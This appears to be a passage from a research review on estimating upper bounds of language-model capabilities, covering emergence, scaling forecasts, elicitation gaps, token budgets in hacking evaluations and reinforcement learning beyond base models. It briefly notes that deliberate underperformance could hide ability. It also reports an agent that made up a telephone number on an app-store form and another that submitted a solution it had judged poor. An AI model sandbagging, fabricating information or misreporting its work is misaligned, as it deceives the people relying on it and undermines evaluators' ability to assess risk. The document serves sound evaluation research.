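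In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models get larger come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, its score is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. At 0.8 per token the score is 11%, at 0.9 it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Accuracy per token can therefore improve gradually while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If researchers instead give credit for each correct token, or measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer, much of the jump disappears.

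Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored models at many stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they used two smooth measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer). All three measures stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain value, then improved. They concluded that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

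Critics also questioned how Schaeffer and his co-authors had counted jumps across a large collection of tests. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the series falls below the threshold that Schaeffer and his co-authors used. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the debate and concludes that, depending on the task, some jumps result from how the test is scored and others are real.

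The dispute matters less to someone who wants an upper bound, because both sides agree that a score can stay near zero and then climb steeply. So a zero on a pass-or-fail test doesn't show how much more compute the model would need to pass. A smoother measure can give earlier warning, but it usually requires a reference answer, so that researchers can track the probability the model assigns to it. No such answer exists for an unproved theorem or an undiscovered security hole. Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six of the emergent tasks improved while scores were still close to random, but noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

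### How often the curves are regular

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them (39%) were predictable. A task counted as predictable if its score followed a straight line, with only small deviations, after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other tasks, the score fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to use, or rose in a late breakthrough.

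The same task can fall into different groups in different experiments. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave an up-and-down curve in one study and a clean one in another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, seemed to have no trend in one study, but only because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see in the other study, which covered a wider range.

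The text on which researchers measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama reached better scores sooner, but when they measured it on computer code, using the same models and questions, the models trained on C4 did.

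The figure of 39% applies to one collection of tasks and a demanding definition of predictability, and better methods may raise it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) offers some grounds for optimism. It describes a method that finds a substitute measure that changes smoothly during training, fits a power law to the early part of the run, and extends it. For pre-training, the forecasts reached about four times the compute used for the fit. For post-training, they reached nearly twice, with an average error of 3.8% of the measure's range, and the best substitutes ranked the models at that stage much as accuracy did. A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether to finish a run, but a forecast over a factor of four is far too short to show what a thousandfold increase in compute would bring.

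### Equal loss, equal ability

The relationship between loss and ability is more regular, and it can hold even if neither follows a simple curve. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 snapshots of models saved during training, measuring each one's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to a range of test questions. Among models trained on the same data, the two losses fell close to a single curve when plotted against each other. Changing the model's size or training settings hardly moved the curve, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network with a quite different design, had little effect. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

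Lourie and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. Models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have similar abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. Their own evidence comes from giving six multiple-choice tests to small models, some of which had randomly varied designs. On some tasks the curve relating accuracy to loss is irregular, but models with the same loss still have about the same accuracy.

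The correspondence therefore supports inferences that a scaling law cannot. If a developer trains two base models of different designs on the same text until both have a loss of 2.0, thorough tests of one are good evidence about what the other can do. This includes tasks on which accuracy doesn't follow a simple curve. If the tested model cannot do something under given conditions, the other probably cannot do it under the same conditions either.

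This is closer to an upper bound than most of the evidence in this area, but it comes from a model that people have already tested. It doesn't cover the next model, whose loss will be one that no model has yet reached. Developers also change their data from one model to the next, and Lourie and colleagues warn that the correspondence then fails. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, and results on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about long tasks with tools. Models with equal loss before post-training may also differ in ability after different kinds of post-training.

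### A boundary drawn through the best models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, leave loss out and go straight from compute to test scores. They also ask about the best models instead of the average ones, which makes their result the closest thing available to a fitted ceiling. Their capability boundary is the 98th percentile of the scores of post-trained models, as a function of the compute that went into pre-training the base model. They describe it with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

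score = y₀ + h · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

Here C is the pre-training compute, y₀ is the level at which the curve starts, h is how far it can rise, and σ is the same squeezing function as in item response theory. The constants a and b determine where the curve rises and how steeply. To keep the curve near the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalises a model that scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. As a result, about 2% of the models lie above the fitted curve.

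The data cover about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves, released between 2022 and 2026. Most have weights that anyone can download. The boundaries below are for 10^24 operations, a little more than Chinchilla's compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 0.83 |
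| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects | 0.56 |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 0.54 |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps about short stories | 0.54 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by dividing models from mid-2022 to March 2025 into four periods. They fitted a curve to the models in each of the first three periods and checked it against the models in the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models at or below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

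That result is weaker than it seems, because the share can never exceed 100%, so even a curve drawn far too high would miss by only two points. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On the penalty used for fitting, which also counts how far the curve is from the scores, the sigmoid did only about a fifth better than the flat line. The boundaries did pass a harder test. When Zhang and colleagues compared them with the newly evaluated models, released up to March 2026, the best new scores still lay below the old curves on most tasks.

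Mathematics was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, more new models than expected beat the old boundary, and the boundary kept rising. Using a related formula with size and release date in place of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 between the earliest and latest dates in their data. An early curve would therefore have been far too low as a limit for models of that size. Over the same period, the boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Part of the increase may reflect longer training, because developers can spend more compute on a model without adding parameters. But the mathematics boundary also rose among models trained with similar amounts of compute, mainly at the highest compute levels.

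A percentile of existing models' scores cannot be a limit on what possible models could score. About 2% of the models used for the fit already score above the line. Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because their data contain many outliers, which is sensible for planning. But an outlier may come from the one developer who has found a better method, and that model would matter most to someone estimating a ceiling.

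The models in the data also reflect the methods that people happened to use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if some rarely used method consistently does better at the same compute. An MMLU boundary drawn at the start of 2022 would have accurately described how people trained models in 2021, and Gopher's 60.0% might well have marked it at around 6 × 10^23 operations. Within months, Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher with no extra compute.

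The horizontal axis is also incomplete, because it counts the operations spent on pre-training the base model but not those spent on post-training. If a developer trains a small model on solutions written by a much larger one, the larger model's compute is left out too. The study therefore supports a claim about what methods known at the time achieve with a given amount of pre-training, but it doesn't establish a ceiling for a given amount of training compute, because the data include a new method only after somebody has used it.

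### Forecasting scores from compute or from the calendar

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores on 38 models, each time fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. They measured the error on the best models of each period. Two methods predicted a score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used that to predict the score. This measure was either the main factor that a model's results on many benchmarks have in common or its Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers.

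| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error from compute | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The best forecast used the release date and the common factor, but not compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date is predictive because newer models have both more compute and better training methods. The forecast is therefore useful for guessing what will exist next January, but not for setting a compute limit, because it doesn't show what a developer could do with a fixed number of operations. Its errors are also rough estimates, because few models in each period were the best of their time.

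Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. The 33-point gap is due purely to how much effort people put into elicitation. They added that both figures might be too low, because they had not allowed for growth in test-time compute.

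Human forecasters have been no better at finding an upper limit. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast fifteen months early.

Developers have largely stopped publishing how much compute they use, so outsiders often lack the value of C that these formulas require. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 whose weights are not public, 19 had no estimate of training compute, including every one released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. Costa adds that the gaps are unlikely to be random, because disclosure depends on the developer and the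 date.

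## How much ability do tests miss?

Scaling curves summarise many models, so people who want to know the limits of a particular model have to test it. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the best that anyone could have got from the same model, and it can be very large. In 2024, a new scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on software-exploitation tasks from 5% to 71%, with no change to the model's weights. The 71% was with one attempt at each task, and with several attempts the same model reached 100%.

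Barnett and Thiergart use this case to argue that testing cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4 Turbo was not deliberately underperforming. A model can score far below its ability if testers choose a poor prompt or scaffold, leave out a tool, allow too few attempts or stop the run too early. Deliberate underperformance could widen the gap.

### Why testers cannot tell when to stop

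Testers have no principled way to tell when they have done enough elicitation. The testers who recorded 5% could not have known from their own results that 71% was possible.

Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from material in the prompt, without any change to their weights. A model that can do most steps of a dangerous task might learn the missing one from a manual in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails the test for each step might look safe, yet reach the required level after seeing a few worked examples. Testing the steps separately therefore doesn't show the limit of a model's ability to do the whole task.

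To assess the risk of misuse, testers only need to draw more ability out of a model than the likely attackers could. They may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if somebody publishes or steals the weights, and a government with large resources might outdo them anyway. Outdoing human attackers isn't enough to assess the risk from an AI system that acts on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

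The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. The jump from 5% to 71% may be this large because the first scaffold was unusually poor.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

By 2026 the choice between good scaffolds mattered much less, at least on one set of software tasks. In February METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programmers, adds detailed instructions, to-do lists and helper agents.

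To allow for chance, METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what a coin toss would give. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better with Codex, OpenAI's own programming scaffold, than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them.

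The transcripts suggest that the specialised scaffolds didn't help partly because people mostly use them in conversation. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR's tester thought that small changes, such as a prompt encouraging the model not to give up early, might improve scores moderately.

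Comparing existing scaffolds cannot rule out a better one that nobody has built. But stronger models may need less scaffolding. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

A missing tool can limit a model more than a poor scaffold does. A model without a browser cannot submit a web form, however well it understands the questions. Long tasks also require some form of memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses software that replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary written by the model, so the run can continue after the window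 would have filled up.

### What a run of failures can show

If a model fails a task n times in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with those failures, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to the 3/n rule, but testers often make only a few attempts at each task.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
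| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that has failed all five attempts at a task might still succeed almost half the time. Even after 300 straight failures, its success rate could still be 1%, which would give it a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of solving the task at least once in 500 attempts.

Adding up failures on different tasks does not rule out high ability on one of them. Suppose a model fails five times on each of 60 tasks. At 95% confidence, those 300 failures put a limit of about 1% only on the model's average success rate across the tasks. The model could have a 45% chance of success on one task and no chance on the others, and the average would be 0.75%.

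Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers. In a July review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) gives the example of DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, which solved close to 0% of its problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Without an automatic checker, somebody has to pick the right answer from the samples. The usual methods, such as taking the most common answer, stop improving after several hundred samples, so the model may have produced a correct answer that nobody can identify.

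All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. The blogger joyemang33 points out that this is the simplest model behind the usual curves for repeated sampling, and that agents depart from it when they use a failed attempt to revise the next one. Such an agent may have a better chance on its tenth attempt than on its first, so a limit calculated from its early failures would be too low.

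Attempts can also be too alike. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On four of their five main tests, when nobody told the models whether they were right, at least 92% of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. If 300 failed attempts are all copies of the first, they give no more information than one, and the upper limit on the success rate is 95%, not 1%.

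A fault in the test can make every attempt fail. METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Finding that error required reading the transcripts, since repeating the test would not have exposed it.

### Letting the model work longer

Until late 2025, models' success rates on hacking exercises soon levelled off as they were given more tokens, because they lost track of what they had done and struggled to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how this changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran private sets of exercises with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models from November 2025 kept improving at budgets where earlier ones gained little. About 8% of AISI's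 tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any attempt succeeded.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, a tester would spend $3,550 to make five attempts at each of 71 tasks. An attacker interested in only one of those tasks could spend the same amount on 355 attempts at it, and so explore it much more thoroughly.

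Longer exercises gave similar results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. The larger network takes 32 steps to break into fully, and the best run completed 22. The other involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and even the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

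AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model has an 80% chance of success. On the institute's shorter hacking exercises, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tester who used only the lower limit would therefore have underestimated both the latest models' ability and how fast models were improving.

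The cause seems to be that longer tasks take models more tokens, much as they take people more hours. AISI looked at 78 of its own hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each one. The figures roughly followed a power law,

tokens needed ≈ k · (human time)^β,

where k is a constant and β lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a tester who doesn't check how the runs ended may mistake an empty budget for a missing ability.

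The power law also suggests that tokens were not the only limit. With β at 1.0 or below, a 20-fold increase in tokens, from 2.5 to 50 million, should have been enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the time horizon grew only sevenfold. The calculation is rough because individual tasks vary widely around the trend and human times are estimates. For example, AISI has put the time an expert would need for the 32-step attack at 14 hours in one place and about 20 in another.

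Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that can both contribute to a rising curve. At first, a model uses more tokens because the tasks are bigger, and its cost stays a constant fraction of a person's. Beyond some task length, it needs more and more tokens for each further improvement. More capable models reach that point at longer task lengths.

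Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the smooth overall curves by looking at individual tasks. Successful runs of a given task need broadly similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success climbs from low to high over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Suppose ten tasks need 1 million tokens, 2 million, 4 million and so on. Each doubling of the budget brings one more task within reach, so the overall success rate climbs steadily despite the fairly abrupt threshold for each task. A straight line fitted to the overall rate doesn't show whether a larger budget would soon bring a feared task within reach or never would. The researchers also found that the tasks newly solved by each generation of models are hard to predict. However, a small test of 20 runs capped at a million tokens was enough to rank the generations.

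### Why one report found a gain of 25% and another almost none

AISI's two accounts of its software tests seem inconsistent. *More compute, more capability* reports that larger budgets raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, while McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points on the same benchmarks.

McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with one simple scaffold and ten runs per task. In half of the runs, they told the model after each submission whether it was right or how many points it had earned. The table compares results under each test's usual budget with results under the larger budget they allowed, averaged over models and both kinds of run.

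| Test | What it covers | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
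| HealthBench Hard | difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two accounts start from different token budgets. The 25% figure covers the whole increase from 1 to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start from the upper end of what other testers already allow, where most of that improvement has already happened. They had to estimate this starting point for the software tests, because the public rankings limit time or turns instead of tokens.

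The small gain on TerminalBench also doesn't show a plateau. On a logarithmic scale, going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase, so a gain of 1.3 points over that range is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about 1 point per tenfold increase, so that curve had almost levelled off.

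The mathematics result is less certain than the others because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets, so testers who stopped all six at a small budget would have missed much of the difference between them.

### Curves that flatten

In other tests, extra tokens brought little benefit. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, a preliminary measurement of the model's time horizon barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling one model's budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens only negligibly improved its performance on a set of hacking tasks. Success rates had begun to rise much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens. METR's fourfold increase is a stronger test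 than this doubling, which is fairly weak.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for plateaus. Barnett mentored the project, which was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a ban would be less effective if people could make up for less training by using more computation when running a model.

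Ruiloba Portilla took published results on four benchmarks, grouped them by the number of tokens each model had used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models from every half-year period showed diminishing returns, and beyond a certain number of tokens their scores levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla infers that, if the pattern holds, there is an upper limit to what extra test-time compute can add at each level of training compute.

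Below that limit, training compute and test-time compute can substitute for each other. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The token counts behind this estimate give a smaller factor of 14. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Both factors fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute. A single comparison on one benchmark cannot narrow that range much.

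The plateaus are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they look. The 1.6 million tokens cover a run of the whole 198-question benchmark, which is at most about 8,000 tokens per question, while AISI's hacking exercises allowed 50 million for one task. Each curve also joins the scores of different models, and the models that used the most tokens were often not the strongest, so their scores don't show what the strongest model would have done with more tokens. Top-scoring models also generally used more tokens over time, so a plateau drawn from one year's models would have been placed at too few tokens for the next year's.

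Ruiloba Portilla left out repeated sampling and suggests it for further work. The omission matters because a model that has stopped improving within one attempt can still do better by starting over. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that a single attempt at a software task typically levels off, but the success rate can keep rising with a larger number of shorter, independent attempts.

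### Whether the model or the test has run out

Testers often report the score at which extra spending stops helping. METR notes that this score isn't well defined if results keep improving as spending increases. If results do level off, the tester has to find out why.

If many runs stop at the token or time limit, the tester has measured that limit rather than the model's ability. On TerminalBench, when the models received no feedback, about a third of runs used up the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% ended with the model repeating itself. Repetition is better evidence that the model has no new approaches left, though a hint or a new prompt might still produce one. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, repeated submissions added 9 points when the models received no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. That kind of feedback is realistic for code or formal proofs, which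 a program can check, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

Dividing the same token budget among several attempts can reveal that a plateau is false. In the AISI study, HealthBench had the clearest plateau, with all six models levelling off within 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten attempts and counted only the best, the share of conversations in which a model passed a set score rose from 50% to 78%. The plateau therefore applied to single long runs and wasn't a limit on what the models could write. Some of the improvement depends on a grader who can pick the best of ten answers, which a patient usually can't do. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget made three of the newest models do slightly worse, because each attempt became too short.

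Comparing models in the same set-up helps to rule out a fault in the test. On the 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, but newer models got further with very similar scaffolds and budgets, so the network was not what had stopped Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, also levelled off, but at a high score, with few steps left to gain. Only Sonnet 4.5's plateau is therefore good evidence of something the model couldn't do.

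A plateau is more likely to reflect a limit of the model if it persists when testers change the scaffold, the feedback and the number of attempts, and if another model can solve the tasks under the same conditions. This evidence supports a working bound on the model's ability under the kinds of elicitation that the testers tried. The bound doesn't cover further training or scaffolds that nobody has built.

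### Tests in the real world

An agent can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It may fail to book a flight, for example, because the website asks it to prove that it is human. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers give an agent one long task in a realistic setting, step in when something irrelevant blocks it, and read the full record of what it did. Such tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having a team of agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

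For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had a computer, an email account and a developer account. It took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. Humans stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth intervention would have been unnecessary if the agent had not lost track of the login details it had been given. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on writing and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

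A conventional test of coding skill would have missed most of this work, and a fully automatic one might have recorded a failure at the first security prompt. It might also have missed that the app's sound switch does nothing and that the agent made up a telephone number when Apple's form asked for one.

Kapoor and colleagues say the aim of such tests is to find the upper bound of what agents can do. In terms of capability ceilings, a success is still a lower bound, though usually a higher one than a benchmark would have given. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of the success is due to the agent. Other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly, because Apple's reviewers and the information on the internet keep changing. One success also does not establish reliability. By the same arithmetic as for failures, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with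 a success rate as low as 5%.

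## Does the original model limit what further training can bring out?

Testers who are allowed to retrain a model can often get more out of it than testers who can only prompt it, but nobody can try every kind of retraining. Many researchers suspect that post-training adds little to a base model and mostly surfaces abilities that are already there. If they are right, testers might be able to find a ceiling without trying every kind. They could draw so many samples from the base model that almost everything it can do appears at least once, and the result would be a ceiling on every model later made from it.

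### Success in at least one of k attempts

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers don't know p, so they draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c right ones, and use an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021:

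pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer.

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and gets it right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and in 56 of them all three are wrong, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 49%, but that method underestimates pass@3 on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

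A model that leads at small k can fall behind at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 10% of the time, while a trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one sample per problem, the trained model leads by 45% to 10%. The base model overtakes it at seven samples, and by fifty the base model scores over 99% while the trained model stays at 50%.

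### The case for a base-model limit

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers or programs that passed their tests. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k grew to 128 or 1,024, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 samples.

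In one of their own training runs, researchers tracked how a model with 7 billion parameters performed on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". To rule out lucky guesses, they checked 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved but nearly always got wrong, and found at least one fully sound solution to 24 of them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition exam, the trained model solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

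Their perplexity evidence is also weaker than it looks. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions and got values typical of the base model's own more probable solutions. This suggests that the trained model's writing resembles the base model's, but it doesn't show how often the base model would reach a right answer. Perplexity is an average per token, so a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of about 10^-41, as does any equally long wrong solution with the same perplexity.

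In Yue and colleagues' results, the base model is also better described as catching up with the trained models than as overtaking them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, models trained with six different reinforcement learning methods solved 96.4% to 97.4% of the problems when given 256 samples, against 96.2% for the base model. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, a kind of post-training that fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, clearly did go past the base model. So even by their account, the base model limits what some kinds of further training can bring out, but not all.

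### Getting past a run of failures

Ordinary reinforcement learning has an obvious difficulty with problems that a model never solves. In GRPO, the most common method in these studies, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a score of

(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one attempt in eight is right, it scores about +2.6 and the others −0.4, so training makes answers like the right one more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will get a right answer in less than 1% of groups of eight. This explains why trained models tend to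 stay near what the base model can already do. It also suggests that giving them some other signal until they start to succeed could get them further.

One approach is to train for longer on more varied problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. It solved some puzzles that the original model had failed in every sample. But on several mathematics tests its score at large k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues accept ProRL as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but note that such a large and mixed training set makes it hard to tell how a new strategy arose.

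Sun and colleagues' own experiment used a single family of problems that no model could have seen before. The problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories. The task was to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. They used 742 problems for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, which had 4 billion parameters and was already trained to follow instructions, scored 0% at pass@128.

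Rewarding only perfect programs failed because the model produced none. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. That raised the rate of perfect programs to somewhere below 1%, which was enough for them to switch to rewarding only perfect programs. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model ended at 100% on the test problems.

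If the model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test problems, its average success rate was below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. Training therefore raised it more than four thousandfold. The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it failed in all 128 samples. The model may still have had some ability before training, since a success rate of 0.01% would also be consistent with the initial failures. Training also involved far more attempts than the test's 12,800. At the study's default settings of 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, 550 steps amount to about 420,000 attempts.

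Sun and colleagues don't think reinforcement learning always works like this. They found that on easier problems, or with a cruder reward, it mainly made existing skills more reliable. In other tasks, which involved simulating a bouncing ball, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had learned separately, but did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

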